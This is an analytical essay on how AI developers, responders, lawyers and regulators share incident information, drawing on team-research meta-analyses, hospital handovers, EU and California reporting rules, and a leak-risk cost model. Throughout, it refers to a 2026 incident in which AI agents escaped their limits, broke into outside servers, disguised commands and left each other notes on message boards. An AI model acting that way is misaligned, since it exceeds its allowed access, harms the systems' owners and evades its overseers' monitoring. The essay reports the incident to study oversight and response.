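The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task or participants. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. It reports the relationship between information sharing and performance as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall perfectly together. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

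| What the studies compared | Correlation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and performance, all measures | 0.42 | 43 |
| Sharing facts that only one member had, and performance | 0.50 | 25 |
| General openness, and performance | 0.32 | 19 |
| Information sharing and people's ratings of the team | 0.51 | 4 |
| Information sharing and the quality of a decision | 0.45 | 31 |
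| Information sharing and objective results, such as profit | 0.21 | 8 |

If half of all teams shared a lot of information and half shared little, and half of all teams succeeded, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that about 71 per cent of the teams that shared a lot succeeded, against 29 per cent of the others. With a correlation of 0.21, the figures would be roughly 60 and 40 per cent.

The lower figure may be the better guide for incident response, where the important results are objective, such as the time until an agent stops. However, it is based on only eight studies. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch suggest that the effect is weaker because objective results depend partly on things outside a team's control. This also applies to intrusions, where even the best-informed responders may face a flaw that nobody knew about.

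These correlations don't prove that sharing causes success. Many studies of openness asked members to rate their own team's communication, and people who know their team did well may remember the communication as better than it was. The studies of facts held by one member relied more on experiments in which researchers controlled who knew what, so they are better evidence of a cause, but they also used more temporary groups, which are less like workplace teams.

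Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that the teams with the most to gain from sharing information shared the least. Teams shared more when their members were similar (a correlation of 0.22) and when more of them could have found the answer alone (0.52, from only four studies). They were particularly concerned about this in emergency response and medical teams, which need specialists with different training. A team made up of a model tester, a security engineer and a hospital's software manager also combines different training. Teams also shared more when discussions were cooperative (0.57) or structured (0.41), for example when researchers told members to go through all the information before deciding.

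Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies, all of hidden profiles. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full set. The size of the effect depends on whether "eight times" refers to probabilities or odds. If 80 per cent of fully informed groups succeeded, an eightfold fall in probability would leave 10 per cent, but an eightfold fall in odds would leave 33 per cent. Either would be a very large effect. However, researchers built the tasks to mislead each member, so the result does not show how often ordinary decisions go wrong. A developer's staff will often have facts that all point the same way, and they will then reach the right answer without sharing much.

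Hidden profiles can also mislead professionals. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in children's heart care, cites a study in which clinical teams made significantly more wrong diagnoses when a case contained a hidden profile. It also cites Lu and colleagues, who found that computer-mediated groups shared private facts and made decisions as well as face-to-face groups did. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation Of Virtuality And Information Sharing In Teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that virtual teams shared more of the facts that only one member held but were less open in general. A developer whose staff communicate through tickets and chat is therefore not necessarily at a disadvantage, as long as the facts reach a channel the other group reads.

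More recently, Marlow and four co-authors (2018) found in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* that the quality of a team's communication had a significantly stronger relationship with performance than its frequency did. This is a reason for a developer not to copy every alert to every group. Doing so would raise the frequency but could easily lower the quality, since a responder would have to find the few important lines among hundreds of routine ones.

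Most hidden-profile experiments also give members a common goal, which a release team under a deadline and a responder who wants to stop a test may not have. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (2020) compared discussion groups with information markets, in which people trade on what they believe. Groups did better when participants' interests agreed, and markets did better when those interests conflicted. Participants trusted groups more than markets to uncover the hidden facts. The result suggests that a developer's leaders should be careful about relying on a meeting between people who want different things, although a market on whether an agent is dangerous would be awkward to run.

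AI agents can fail in the same way. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent in a group gets the common facts and a private clue. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models repeated many of the human failures. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) sets out criteria for a fair test of how well agents pool information. Agents should solve a task at least about 80 per cent of the time when they have all the facts, and no more than about 20 per cent of the time before discussion when the facts are divided among them. If a group fails such a task, it pooled information poorly, since its members could have solved the task with all the facts.

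The HiddenBench results come from models available in 2025, and later models may do better. The results still matter to responders, who increasingly use agents to search records too large for people to read. If a developer gives each agent one part of the logs and asks the group for a verdict, the agents could miss a pattern that one of them would have recognised with the full record.

### Hospital handovers

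At the end of a shift, a hospital doctor hands responsibility for patients to a colleague, much as an on-call responder hands over an open alert. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied a handover procedure called I-PASS. They compared errors over 10,740 admissions before and after junior doctors training in paediatrics at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada adopted it.

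Each letter of I-PASS stands for a part of the handover. The outgoing doctor starts with *illness severity*, so that the incoming doctor knows which patients to worry about, then gives a *patient summary* covering the diagnosis and treatment so far, and an *action list* of what needs doing and when. The outgoing doctor also explains what may go wrong and how to respond (*situation awareness and contingency planning*). Finally, the incoming doctor gives a *synthesis*, repeating the main points and asking questions, so that they can catch any misunderstanding while both are still there. The hospitals also held workshops and practice sessions, had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to help doctors keep up the new habits.

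Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The doctors' spoken handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient, and the time doctors spent with patients and families did not change significantly.

The comparison included no hospitals that kept the old procedure over the same period, so errors might have fallen anyway, because of other safety work or because doctors took more care while researchers were watching. However, harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 to 2.8 per 100), as one would expect if better handovers were responsible. If the patients had been less ill in the later period, this figure would probably have fallen too. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors. The hospitals also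 introduced all parts of the programme at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the five-part format and how much from the training and supervision.

Later studies mostly support I-PASS, although they measured different outcomes. A 2023 follow-up by Starmer and colleagues covered 32 hospitals and several medical specialties. Doctors reported 47 per cent fewer harmful events linked to handovers, but part of the fall could reflect changes in what they noticed or chose to report. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled trial of an adapted version in eight intensive care units. The units switched to the new procedure in random order, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. Clinicians were less likely to say that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but patients' time in intensive care and on a ventilator did not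 fall significantly.

An AI developer could copy the I-PASS format almost directly. On 27 June, the responders at OpenAI could have noted under contingency planning that anyone who saw the package server behave oddly should suspect the agents. The note would still have had to reach the leaders who handled the server's failure on 5 July. I-PASS improves conversations that would happen anyway, between people who already know of each other. It would have helped less in late May, when the internal team that noticed the message board may have had no obvious colleague to tell.

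The size of the benefit is much harder to apply to AI teams. Before I-PASS, there was about one error for every four admissions, often enough to detect an improvement within months. Serious AI incidents are too rare for that. A developer could instead count something more frequent, such as alerts that one shift dismissed and a later shift had to reopen. This would test whether handovers had improved, but not whether better handovers prevented break-ins.

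### Lawyers in cyber incident response

Companies that suffer a cyberattack often have a financial reason not to record what went wrong. In the United States, someone who sues a company can require it to produce relevant documents, a process called discovery. If an investigator wrote that the company failed to install a security update, the people suing can use that against it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice and can extend to an outside investigator who helps the lawyer give it. A related rule protects material prepared in anticipation of a lawsuit.

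In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) studied how pursuing these protections affects investigations. They interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical responders, 16 people who worked in insurance, and five others, including recruiters and regulators. The interviewees included staff from 70 per cent of the law firms and 65 per cent of the response firms that the researchers had identified as working with more than two cyber insurers.

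When an insured company discovers a breach, it calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually runs. The lawyer recommends a response firm from the insurer's approved list and often hires it on the victim's behalf, mainly to keep the findings confidential. A few law firms handle much of this work (one was on the lists of 20 insurers in 2022), so their preferences influence many investigations. One responder told the researchers that response firms share spreadsheets showing how particular law firms, and even individual lawyers, want investigations presented.

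The lawyers' methods varied, but most interviewees described discouraging investigators from producing formal reports or writing down the steps needed to fix the problem. When an investigator did write a report, some lawyers suggested changes that obscured the root cause or the measures that could have prevented the breach. Lawyers typically advised against giving written findings to insurers or regulators and often restricted access to any existing documents. They also added contractual and communication steps that slowed the response.

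These practices can interfere with both repair and learning. An engineer who hears ten repair steps on a call may forget one, and a colleague who joins the next week has no written record to consult. Insurers are well placed to compare hundreds of attacks, but Woods and colleagues found that they relied on verbal reports, which are much harder to analyse for common causes. Legal caution also gives companies another reason to omit learning and improving, which an older edition of the US government guide later revised by Nelson and colleagues described as one of the most important parts of incident response and the one most often omitted.

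Woods and colleagues did not measure the size of the damage, such as how many hours the legal steps added or whether companies without a written report suffered more repeat attacks. Interviewees may also have remembered the most frustrating cases best. To guard against errors, the researchers sent participants a written summary of the findings about lawyers and invited comments. They had checked their earlier findings about insurance at a public online workshop, but the lawyers indicated that they would not attend one. The study is therefore good evidence that these practices exist and are common among insured American companies, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they do.

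The lawyers have a reasonable justification. Their duty is to the company that hired them, and a confidential investigation may reduce the damages or fines it has to pay. Early findings are often wrong, and a mistaken first draft can reappear in court years later. Without protection, a company might also avoid investigating thoroughly, because each weakness it found could become evidence against it. A workshop participant defended the insurers' approved lists, arguing that firms with agreed contracts and prices can start work together without negotiating during a crisis.

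Court decisions have strengthened the lawyers' reasons for restricting access. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that the security company Mandiant had written about the bank's data breach, although a law firm had overseen the work. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. The decision gives lawyers good reason to withhold the next report from more people, including some who could use it to prevent another breach.

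Separate investigations can reduce the conflict. After the retailer Target suffered a breach in 2013, one team investigated the causes for ordinary business purposes while another helped the company's lawyers. In 2015, a court largely upheld the confidentiality of the lawyers' investigation. Running two investigations costs more, and the ordinary report remains open to discovery, but engineers get a document they can use. A guide published on Mondaq in June 2026 still suggested hiring investigators through legal counsel to help keep the investigation privileged.

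Lawyers took part in at least one of the AI investigations. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion that it retained outside experts to assist its counsel. This is ordinary practice after a serious breach and isn't evidence that anyone suppressed findings. OpenAI published a long and often unflattering account, which shows that a company can involve lawyers and still disclose a great deal. It did not discuss the staff's reasoning, and possible reasons include legal caution, concern for employees' privacy, or a decision to concentrate on the models.

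The interview findings apply best to the period after an incident, when a developer faces possible lawsuits and official inquiries, as OpenAI now does. They apply less to the first hours, because a developer with its own security staff doesn't need an insurer's hotline to find a responder. Failing to write down lessons also harms a developer more, because the people who train the next model often weren't on the call where responders discussed the previous one.

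Privilege also covers less than nervous staff may assume. It can protect what a company tells its lawyer, but it does not make the underlying facts secret. Responders can tell the release team in writing that agents have taken administrator control of a server, and discuss who may be liable separately with counsel. That message might later be disclosed in a lawsuit, but without it, the release team could restart the tests on a server that agents still control.

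## Rules on who must be told

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to write findings down, but some rules now require AI developers to record findings and report them. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and developers can sign a code of practice that spells those duties out. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Both laws are mainly about informing regulators and the public, and neither contains a general duty for one team inside a developer to inform another. Developers also have their own written policies.

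### A test result before a launch

Suppose an OpenAI release team finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into well-defended servers without human help. Several groups outside the team are entitled to be told some version of this finding.

| Recipient | What the developer provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | A full report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
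| The public, under SB 53 | A summary of the risk assessment and its results | By the time the developer deploys the model |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Companies that build on the model, under the AI Act | Documentation of its capabilities and limitations | When they intend to integrate it; within 14 days for extra information they request under the code |
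| OpenAI's own staff | A summary of test results, if they ask | No deadline |

The European Commission's AI Office gets the most complete account. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

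California requires the two summaries only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The summaries cover catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. In the published version, a developer can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity.

The companies that build on the model may learn much less. The AI Act sets minimum contents for the documentation they receive, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration and information about its training data. The list does not include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Act separately requires the documentation to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a builder could argue that it should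 mention an ability to break into servers. But the developer may protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and a builder who has not heard of the test is unlikely to ask about it.

The duty also covers only companies that build AI systems. A hospital that makes its own appointment assistant from a developer's model would normally qualify, but one that buys a finished assistant has to rely on whatever the seller passes on.

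The entry for OpenAI's staff comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. It notes that OpenAI employees may request summaries of test results. A safety responder could get the finding this way, but only if she knows or suspects that it exists.

### Anthropic's reports to its own staff

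Anthropic goes further by sending reports to staff without waiting for them to ask. It has changed who receives what twice since 2025.

| Version of its Responsible Scaling Policy | All staff with regular clearance | A smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Summaries without highly sensitive information | Minimally redacted reports |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unredacted reports | No separate tier |
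| 3.4, July 2026 | Minimally redacted reports | Unredacted reports, for at least 200 employees |

The tiered sharing of 2025 therefore continues in a different form. Ordinary staff now receive more than they did then, but less than they did in the spring of 2026. Anthropic explained that some information may matter to its risk assessment but be sensitive enough to need tighter limits on access, especially as the company grows. This concern is reasonable, but the policy does not specify who the 200 are. They may include safety responders, or they may be mostly researchers and managers.

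Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote a Capability Report on whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and a Safeguards Report on its protections. It shared the fuller versions with some staff, partly so they could raise technical safety points. Since February 2026, it has instead written Risk Reports, which cover its models together and appear every three to six months.

A responder who relies on the latest Risk Report may be months behind. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The people on call could be responsible for that model for all 30 days without a formal account of what had changed.

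The governance section of the July policy leaves out two commitments Anthropic made in 2025. One was to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic's standard at the time, and the other was to prepare and rehearse procedures for safety incidents. Anthropic may still do both, because it handles legal requirements in separate documents and a policy doesn't have to list everything a company does.

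### An incident after the test

The same rules cover incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident through several channels, including automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and contact from regulators or the press. Under its incident plan, staff decide whether the event qualifies, how severe it is, which "appropriate internal teams" to notify and whether any law requires a report. The published framework does not name the teams.

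| Type of incident | Who must receive the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| Death of a person | The same | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | The same | 15 days |
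| "Critical safety incident" under SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code, so they apply to developers that signed it. Meta declined to sign in 2025. It is still subject to the AI Act itself, which requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

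After the first report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must keep the records for five years, according to a summary of the code by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's 2025 survey of company practices found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's 2026 framework therefore goes further than what was public a year earlier, though it is vague about the recipients inside the company.

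The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. OpenAI's responders linked the break-in to their agents on 20 July, which would put the reporting deadline at 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the unreleased research model, and that it owed a report only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did less of the damage.

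California's definition is much narrower. It covers incidents in which stolen weights or a loss of control cause death or injury, and harm on the catastrophic scale described above. No such harm has been reported at Hugging Face. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A regulator could argue that the incident qualifies because some of the agents disguised their commands and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, but would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

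### When a developer becomes aware

Under the EU code, the deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonably likely link is enough. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Neither text defines whose knowledge counts as the company's. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models explain which models and companies the duties cover, but don't define this either. OpenAI's framework refers only to "the required deadlines".

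The deadline can vary widely depending on whose knowledge counts. Suppose OpenAI's agent had broken into a European agency's portal instead of Medicare's, and the code applied. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. If the team's knowledge counts, the five days would have ended on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. If the company becomes aware only when its compliance staff conclude that an incident is reportable, the deadline depends on how quickly the security team tells them and how quickly they decide.

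The second reading is hard to defend, because it would reward a company for keeping its compliance staff uninformed. California's Civil Code also counts against it, because it treats a principal, such as an employer, as having notice of whatever its agent knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. If a researcher whose job includes reporting such incidents saw a model break into a hospital's computers, the company would probably have notice that day. A court would still have to decide whether having notice of an incident is the same as discovering it.

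This argument is stronger where a company has told staff exactly what to report. OpenAI's planned list of behaviours that employees must escalate would make it difficult to claim that a researcher who saw one had no duty to report it. That would be good for safety, but it would also give a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer a vaguer list.

Regulators in other fields have addressed when a company counts as aware of an incident. Under US rules on medical devices, a manufacturer becomes aware of most reportable events when any of its employees does. Under EU guidance on medical devices, the countdown to the reporting deadline starts on the day the first employee or representative receives the information. For breaches of personal data, EU guidance allows a short investigation and starts the countdown once the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Under the same guidance,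 companies should have security events reported to a designated person. None of this binds the AI Office, but it suggests how a regulator might reason. By the same reasoning, the countdown would start once a researcher had solid evidence, rather than a vague suspicion, even if the compliance team had not yet heard of it.

It is harder to say when a company becomes aware if each employee knows only some of the facts. Between 16 and 20 July, anyone at OpenAI could have read that an intruder had entered Hugging Face, and some staff knew that agents had earlier escaped their limits, but nobody had connected the two. A rule based on the first employee to know would not have started the countdown, since no employee knew that OpenAI's models were involved. In 1987, a US appeals court held that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been wary of combining employees'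 knowledge, and doing so here would start the countdown before anyone could have met the deadline.

OpenAI's corporate structure also makes it less clear when the EU deadline starts. OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. Most of the people who see an incident first may work for the American company. On a literal reading, the EU deadline might not start until they told their Irish colleagues. A regulator would have good reason to reject that reading, because the two companies operate under a single framework and the Irish one depends on the American one for its information.

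### Reporting channels for employees

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if a manager doesn't pass on a warning. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It may not punish these employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it.

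The law protects some of the most useful information sharing inside a company. A tester who believes that a model poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk can tell a responder who is able to investigate it, even if a secrecy rule forbids it. But the law does not require the tester to do so, and it does not protect every employee equally. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices agents leaving notes on it may not be covered, because assessing AI risk isn't part of the job.

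OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all OpenAI personnel, including contractors. It encourages people to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions and lets them escalate to the compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". Compliance staff consult experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Compliance staff may also conclude that the right people have already considered it.

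The main text of the policy sets times for handling misconduct reports but not AI safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It promises to tell a person who raises a safety concern when the review ends. Safety concerns can take longer to resolve than misconduct such as expenses fraud, but acknowledging either takes only a few minutes. If someone raises a concern about a test due to start within days, a review with no deadline could easily finish too late to be useful.

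The policy also lists using unauthorised communication channels and disclosing information to outsiders as examples of misconduct. An employee who wants to consult an outside researcher therefore has to work out whether the conversation counts as raising a concern or as a leak. Korbak said his former colleagues felt this uncertainty. The rule on reports to public authorities is clearer, because OpenAI tells staff that they may make these reports without informing the company.

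Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name. Reports can go to more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy, and Anthropic updates its board every quarter. In early 2026, it added a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which is useful for someone who has seen something odd but doesn't yet want to accuse anyone (Anthropic, 2026). These channels are for policy breaches, but an agent can behave dangerously even when everyone is following the policy.

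### Early warnings between developers

No law in the EU or California requires a developer to warn its competitors. The main arrangement for doing so is voluntary. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share certain safety information. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the three kinds of information the agreement covers. *Vulnerabilities* include ways to bypass a model's safeguards. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests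 or prepare incident responses.

The agreement easily covers the hypothetical test result, as a capability of concern. It covers the agents' messages on the German wiki less clearly, because nobody was attacking OpenAI's models and the messages did not reveal a way round a safeguard. OpenAI could have described them as evidence of autonomy, but a company that preferred to keep quiet could equally have decided that they fell outside the agreement.

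The Forum distinguishes reportable incidents from early warnings. A reportable incident meets a defined threshold, and the developer notifies a public authority. Early warnings, such as near misses and false alarms, often fall below that threshold, and the Forum thinks companies should generally share them through voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing warnings with each other. It also cautions against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. The EU code largely avoids this problem by letting developers leave the root-cause analysis for a later report.

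Evidence from other industries gives the Forum some support. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They found few systems that tried both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering information. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. The Forum's scope is much narrower. It collects information from companies, and individual employees at a developer have no equivalent place to report a near miss.

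The Forum also has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to comply with any broader duty. It reports that the agreement led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but its 2026 paper gives no examples. The late-May sighting at OpenAI was the kind of early warning that the Forum would let companies share voluntarily. OpenAI could not have shared it through a channel between companies unless the team that saw the message board had first told whoever at OpenAI deals with the Forum.

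### How firm the written promises are

Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 developers' policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so developers could fix much of the weakness by adopting commitments that others have already made.

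Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent for sharing information with other companies and governments, because they specified what they would share and with whom. OpenAI scored 10 per cent. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each scored 10 per cent or less for escalation procedures, while the chipmaker Nvidia scored 75 per cent, partly because it promised regular drills. No developer committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

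The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues also had to use judgement in scoring, and Anthropic and OpenAI have issued new documents since the versions they assessed. But small changes in wording can remove a duty. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August its policy was that it "may" do so.

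OpenAI's 2026 framework is also loose in places. Staff will escalate potential incidents "as appropriate" and may hold a retrospective "if needed". California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but commitments worded this loosely are hard to violate. The penalty may therefore encourage developers to make fewer firm commitments.

### Transfers that no rule covers

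Some of the transfers that mattered most in 2026 fall outside these rules or are covered only in part.

| Transfer | Nearest rule | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Release tester to on-call responder | Summaries on request at OpenAI; periodic Risk Reports at Anthropic | Telling the responder before the model is in use |
| Employee who sees odd behaviour to responders | Company escalation policies; protection for some employees in California | A legal duty to pass on a near miss |
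| Responder to the next shift or to senior leaders | OpenAI's promise to notify "appropriate internal teams" | Which teams, how soon and in how much detail |
| Contractor to the developers it serves | Their contracts | A duty to warn every client about a shared fault |
| Developer to the owner of a system its agent entered | Security custom and OpenAI's voluntary disclosure targets | A general deadline in either law |

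The EU code comes closest to regulating what happens inside a company. Signatories must make particular people responsible for managing systemic risk and for responding to serious incidents. They must also give the teams that evaluate models adequate information, including past test results where relevant, but the code does not require them to give those results to the people on call. The code also encourages a healthy "risk culture", in which staff know how to raise concerns and managers act on them, but a regulator could hardly use that to establish whether a particular responder should have received a particular message.

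External deadlines can still improve internal communication. A company with five days to report a breach has a strong reason to make sure its security team tells its compliance team on the first day. They help least with early warnings, which do not trigger a deadline. When OpenAI's responders found a message board on 27 June, nobody outside the company had suffered any known harm, and neither the code nor SB 53 clearly required the responders to tell anyone.

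## When withholding costs more than sharing

Where no law settles who must hear about a finding, the people who hold it have to decide for themselves. They can compare what another team might gain from it with the risk of a leak and the time it takes to read. Sharing an item with a team is worthwhile when

(chance that it bears on an incident) × (chance that it changes the team's action) × (loss avoided)

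is greater than

(added chance of a leak) × (loss from the leak) + (cost of attention).

Even information that is highly relevant to an incident is worth nothing to a team that would have acted the same way without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a release team has found that a new model can escape its sandbox by misusing a package server. The team must decide whether to tell the 12 responders who will be on call for the model over the next three months. All the numbers in this example are invented.

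| Term | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the finding bears on an incident in that time | 10% |
| Chance that it changes what the responders do | 30% |
| Loss avoided if it does | $5 million |
| Added chance of a leak | 1.2% |
| Loss from a leak | $2 million |
| Cost of attention (12 people, half an hour each, at $150 an hour) | $900 |

The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $150,000. The expected cost is about $25,000, so the team should share the finding.

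Now suppose the finding includes a working attack on software that thousands of other companies use, so a leak would cost $20 million. With every other number unchanged, the expected cost of sharing rises to about $240,000, and the team should withhold the finding. Withholding becomes the better choice once the loss from a leak exceeds about $12.5 million.

Nobody can estimate such numbers precisely, especially for rare events, so the calculation is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. If two managers disagree only about how much harm a leak would do, they can ask an engineer how many companies run the affected software.

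Whether withholding does more harm than sharing also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that counts only its own will withhold too much, because a leaked trade secret hurts the developer, while the harm from withholding can fall on others. While OpenAI waited to report the Medicare intrusion, for example, the risk fell on Services Australia.

### How leak risk grows with the number of people told

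If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of leaking an item, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The example assumes that *p* is 0.1 per cent, so the chance of a leak is 1.2 per cent for 12 people, 4.9 per cent for 50, 18 per cent for 200 and 63 per cent for 1,000. Even with the smaller leak loss of $2 million, telling 200 people would cost about $378,000, far more than the expected benefit of telling the responders.

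The comparison should strictly use the *added* chance of a leak. If *m* people already know, telling *n* more adds (1 − *p*)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]. With 30 people on the release team, telling the 12 responders adds 1.16 percentage points, compared with 1.19 if no one else knew. If 1,000 people already knew, it would add only 0.4 points, so there would be little reason to keep the responders out.

The assumption that leaks are independent often fails. When everyone reads a finding in the same chat channel, a thief who breaks into the channel's server gets it however many readers there are. If that were the only way for the finding to leak, telling more people would add no risk, and the formula would overstate the danger. The formula understates the danger if people guard a secret less carefully once they believe everyone knows it. The risk also varies from person to person, and one spy or aggrieved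 employee may account for nearly all of it. In that case, who hears the finding matters more than how many people do.

### Alert overload

The $900 for attention in the example is small because the responders receive only one item. The cost per item rises as items accumulate. Suppose a responder needs 12 minutes to check an alert properly, so she can check 40 in an eight-hour shift. If colleagues add 40 alerts of little value to the 40 she already receives, and she can't tell which are which, she will check only half. Her chance of reaching the one alert that matters falls from 100 to 50 per cent. The extra alerts therefore do harm mainly by making her less likely to act on the important one, and their senders may never notice.

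Barry Turner, a British sociologist, found a similar problem when he analysed 84 official accident reports. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), the necessary information was often available but buried in a mass of irrelevant information. In other cases, people received it only at the moment of crisis.

A developer can reduce the load on responders by paging them about a few kinds of event and putting everything else in a searchable record. This works when an alert gives the responder something to search for. A responder investigating a faulty package server could look up its earlier faults, but would probably not search for agents leaving each other notes.

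### Conditions that make withholding costly

Withholding information does little harm when responders have days to ask for it, but much more when time is short, even if the holder agrees to share it as soon as someone asks. If an incident causes $50,000 of damage an hour and responders need ten hours to find the right tester and get an answer, the wait costs $500,000. Information that responders would need in the first half hour should therefore reach them before any incident begins.

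When clues are split between teams, withholding can look sensible to each team. In the example with the smaller leak loss, suppose testers and operators each hold one clue. Either clue alone would change the responders' action only 2 per cent of the time, but the two together would change it 40 per cent of the time. Each clue alone is worth $10,000 and costs about $25,000 to share, so both teams withhold. Together, the clues are worth $200,000 and cost about $50,000 to share.

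Two FBI offices held separate clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July, an agent in Phoenix warned several colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to the United States for civil aviation training. In August, the Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student it suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Each case could look like a local matter, but together they gave investigators a reason to check flight schools across the country.

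People easily underestimate an event that fits no category, because they can't point to an earlier incident that began the same way. Choo calls this an "epistemic blind spot". In 2001, American intelligence officials generally expected an attack overseas, and reports of a threat at home did not fit that belief. The OpenAI staff who saw the message board may similarly have thought it was very unlikely to matter.

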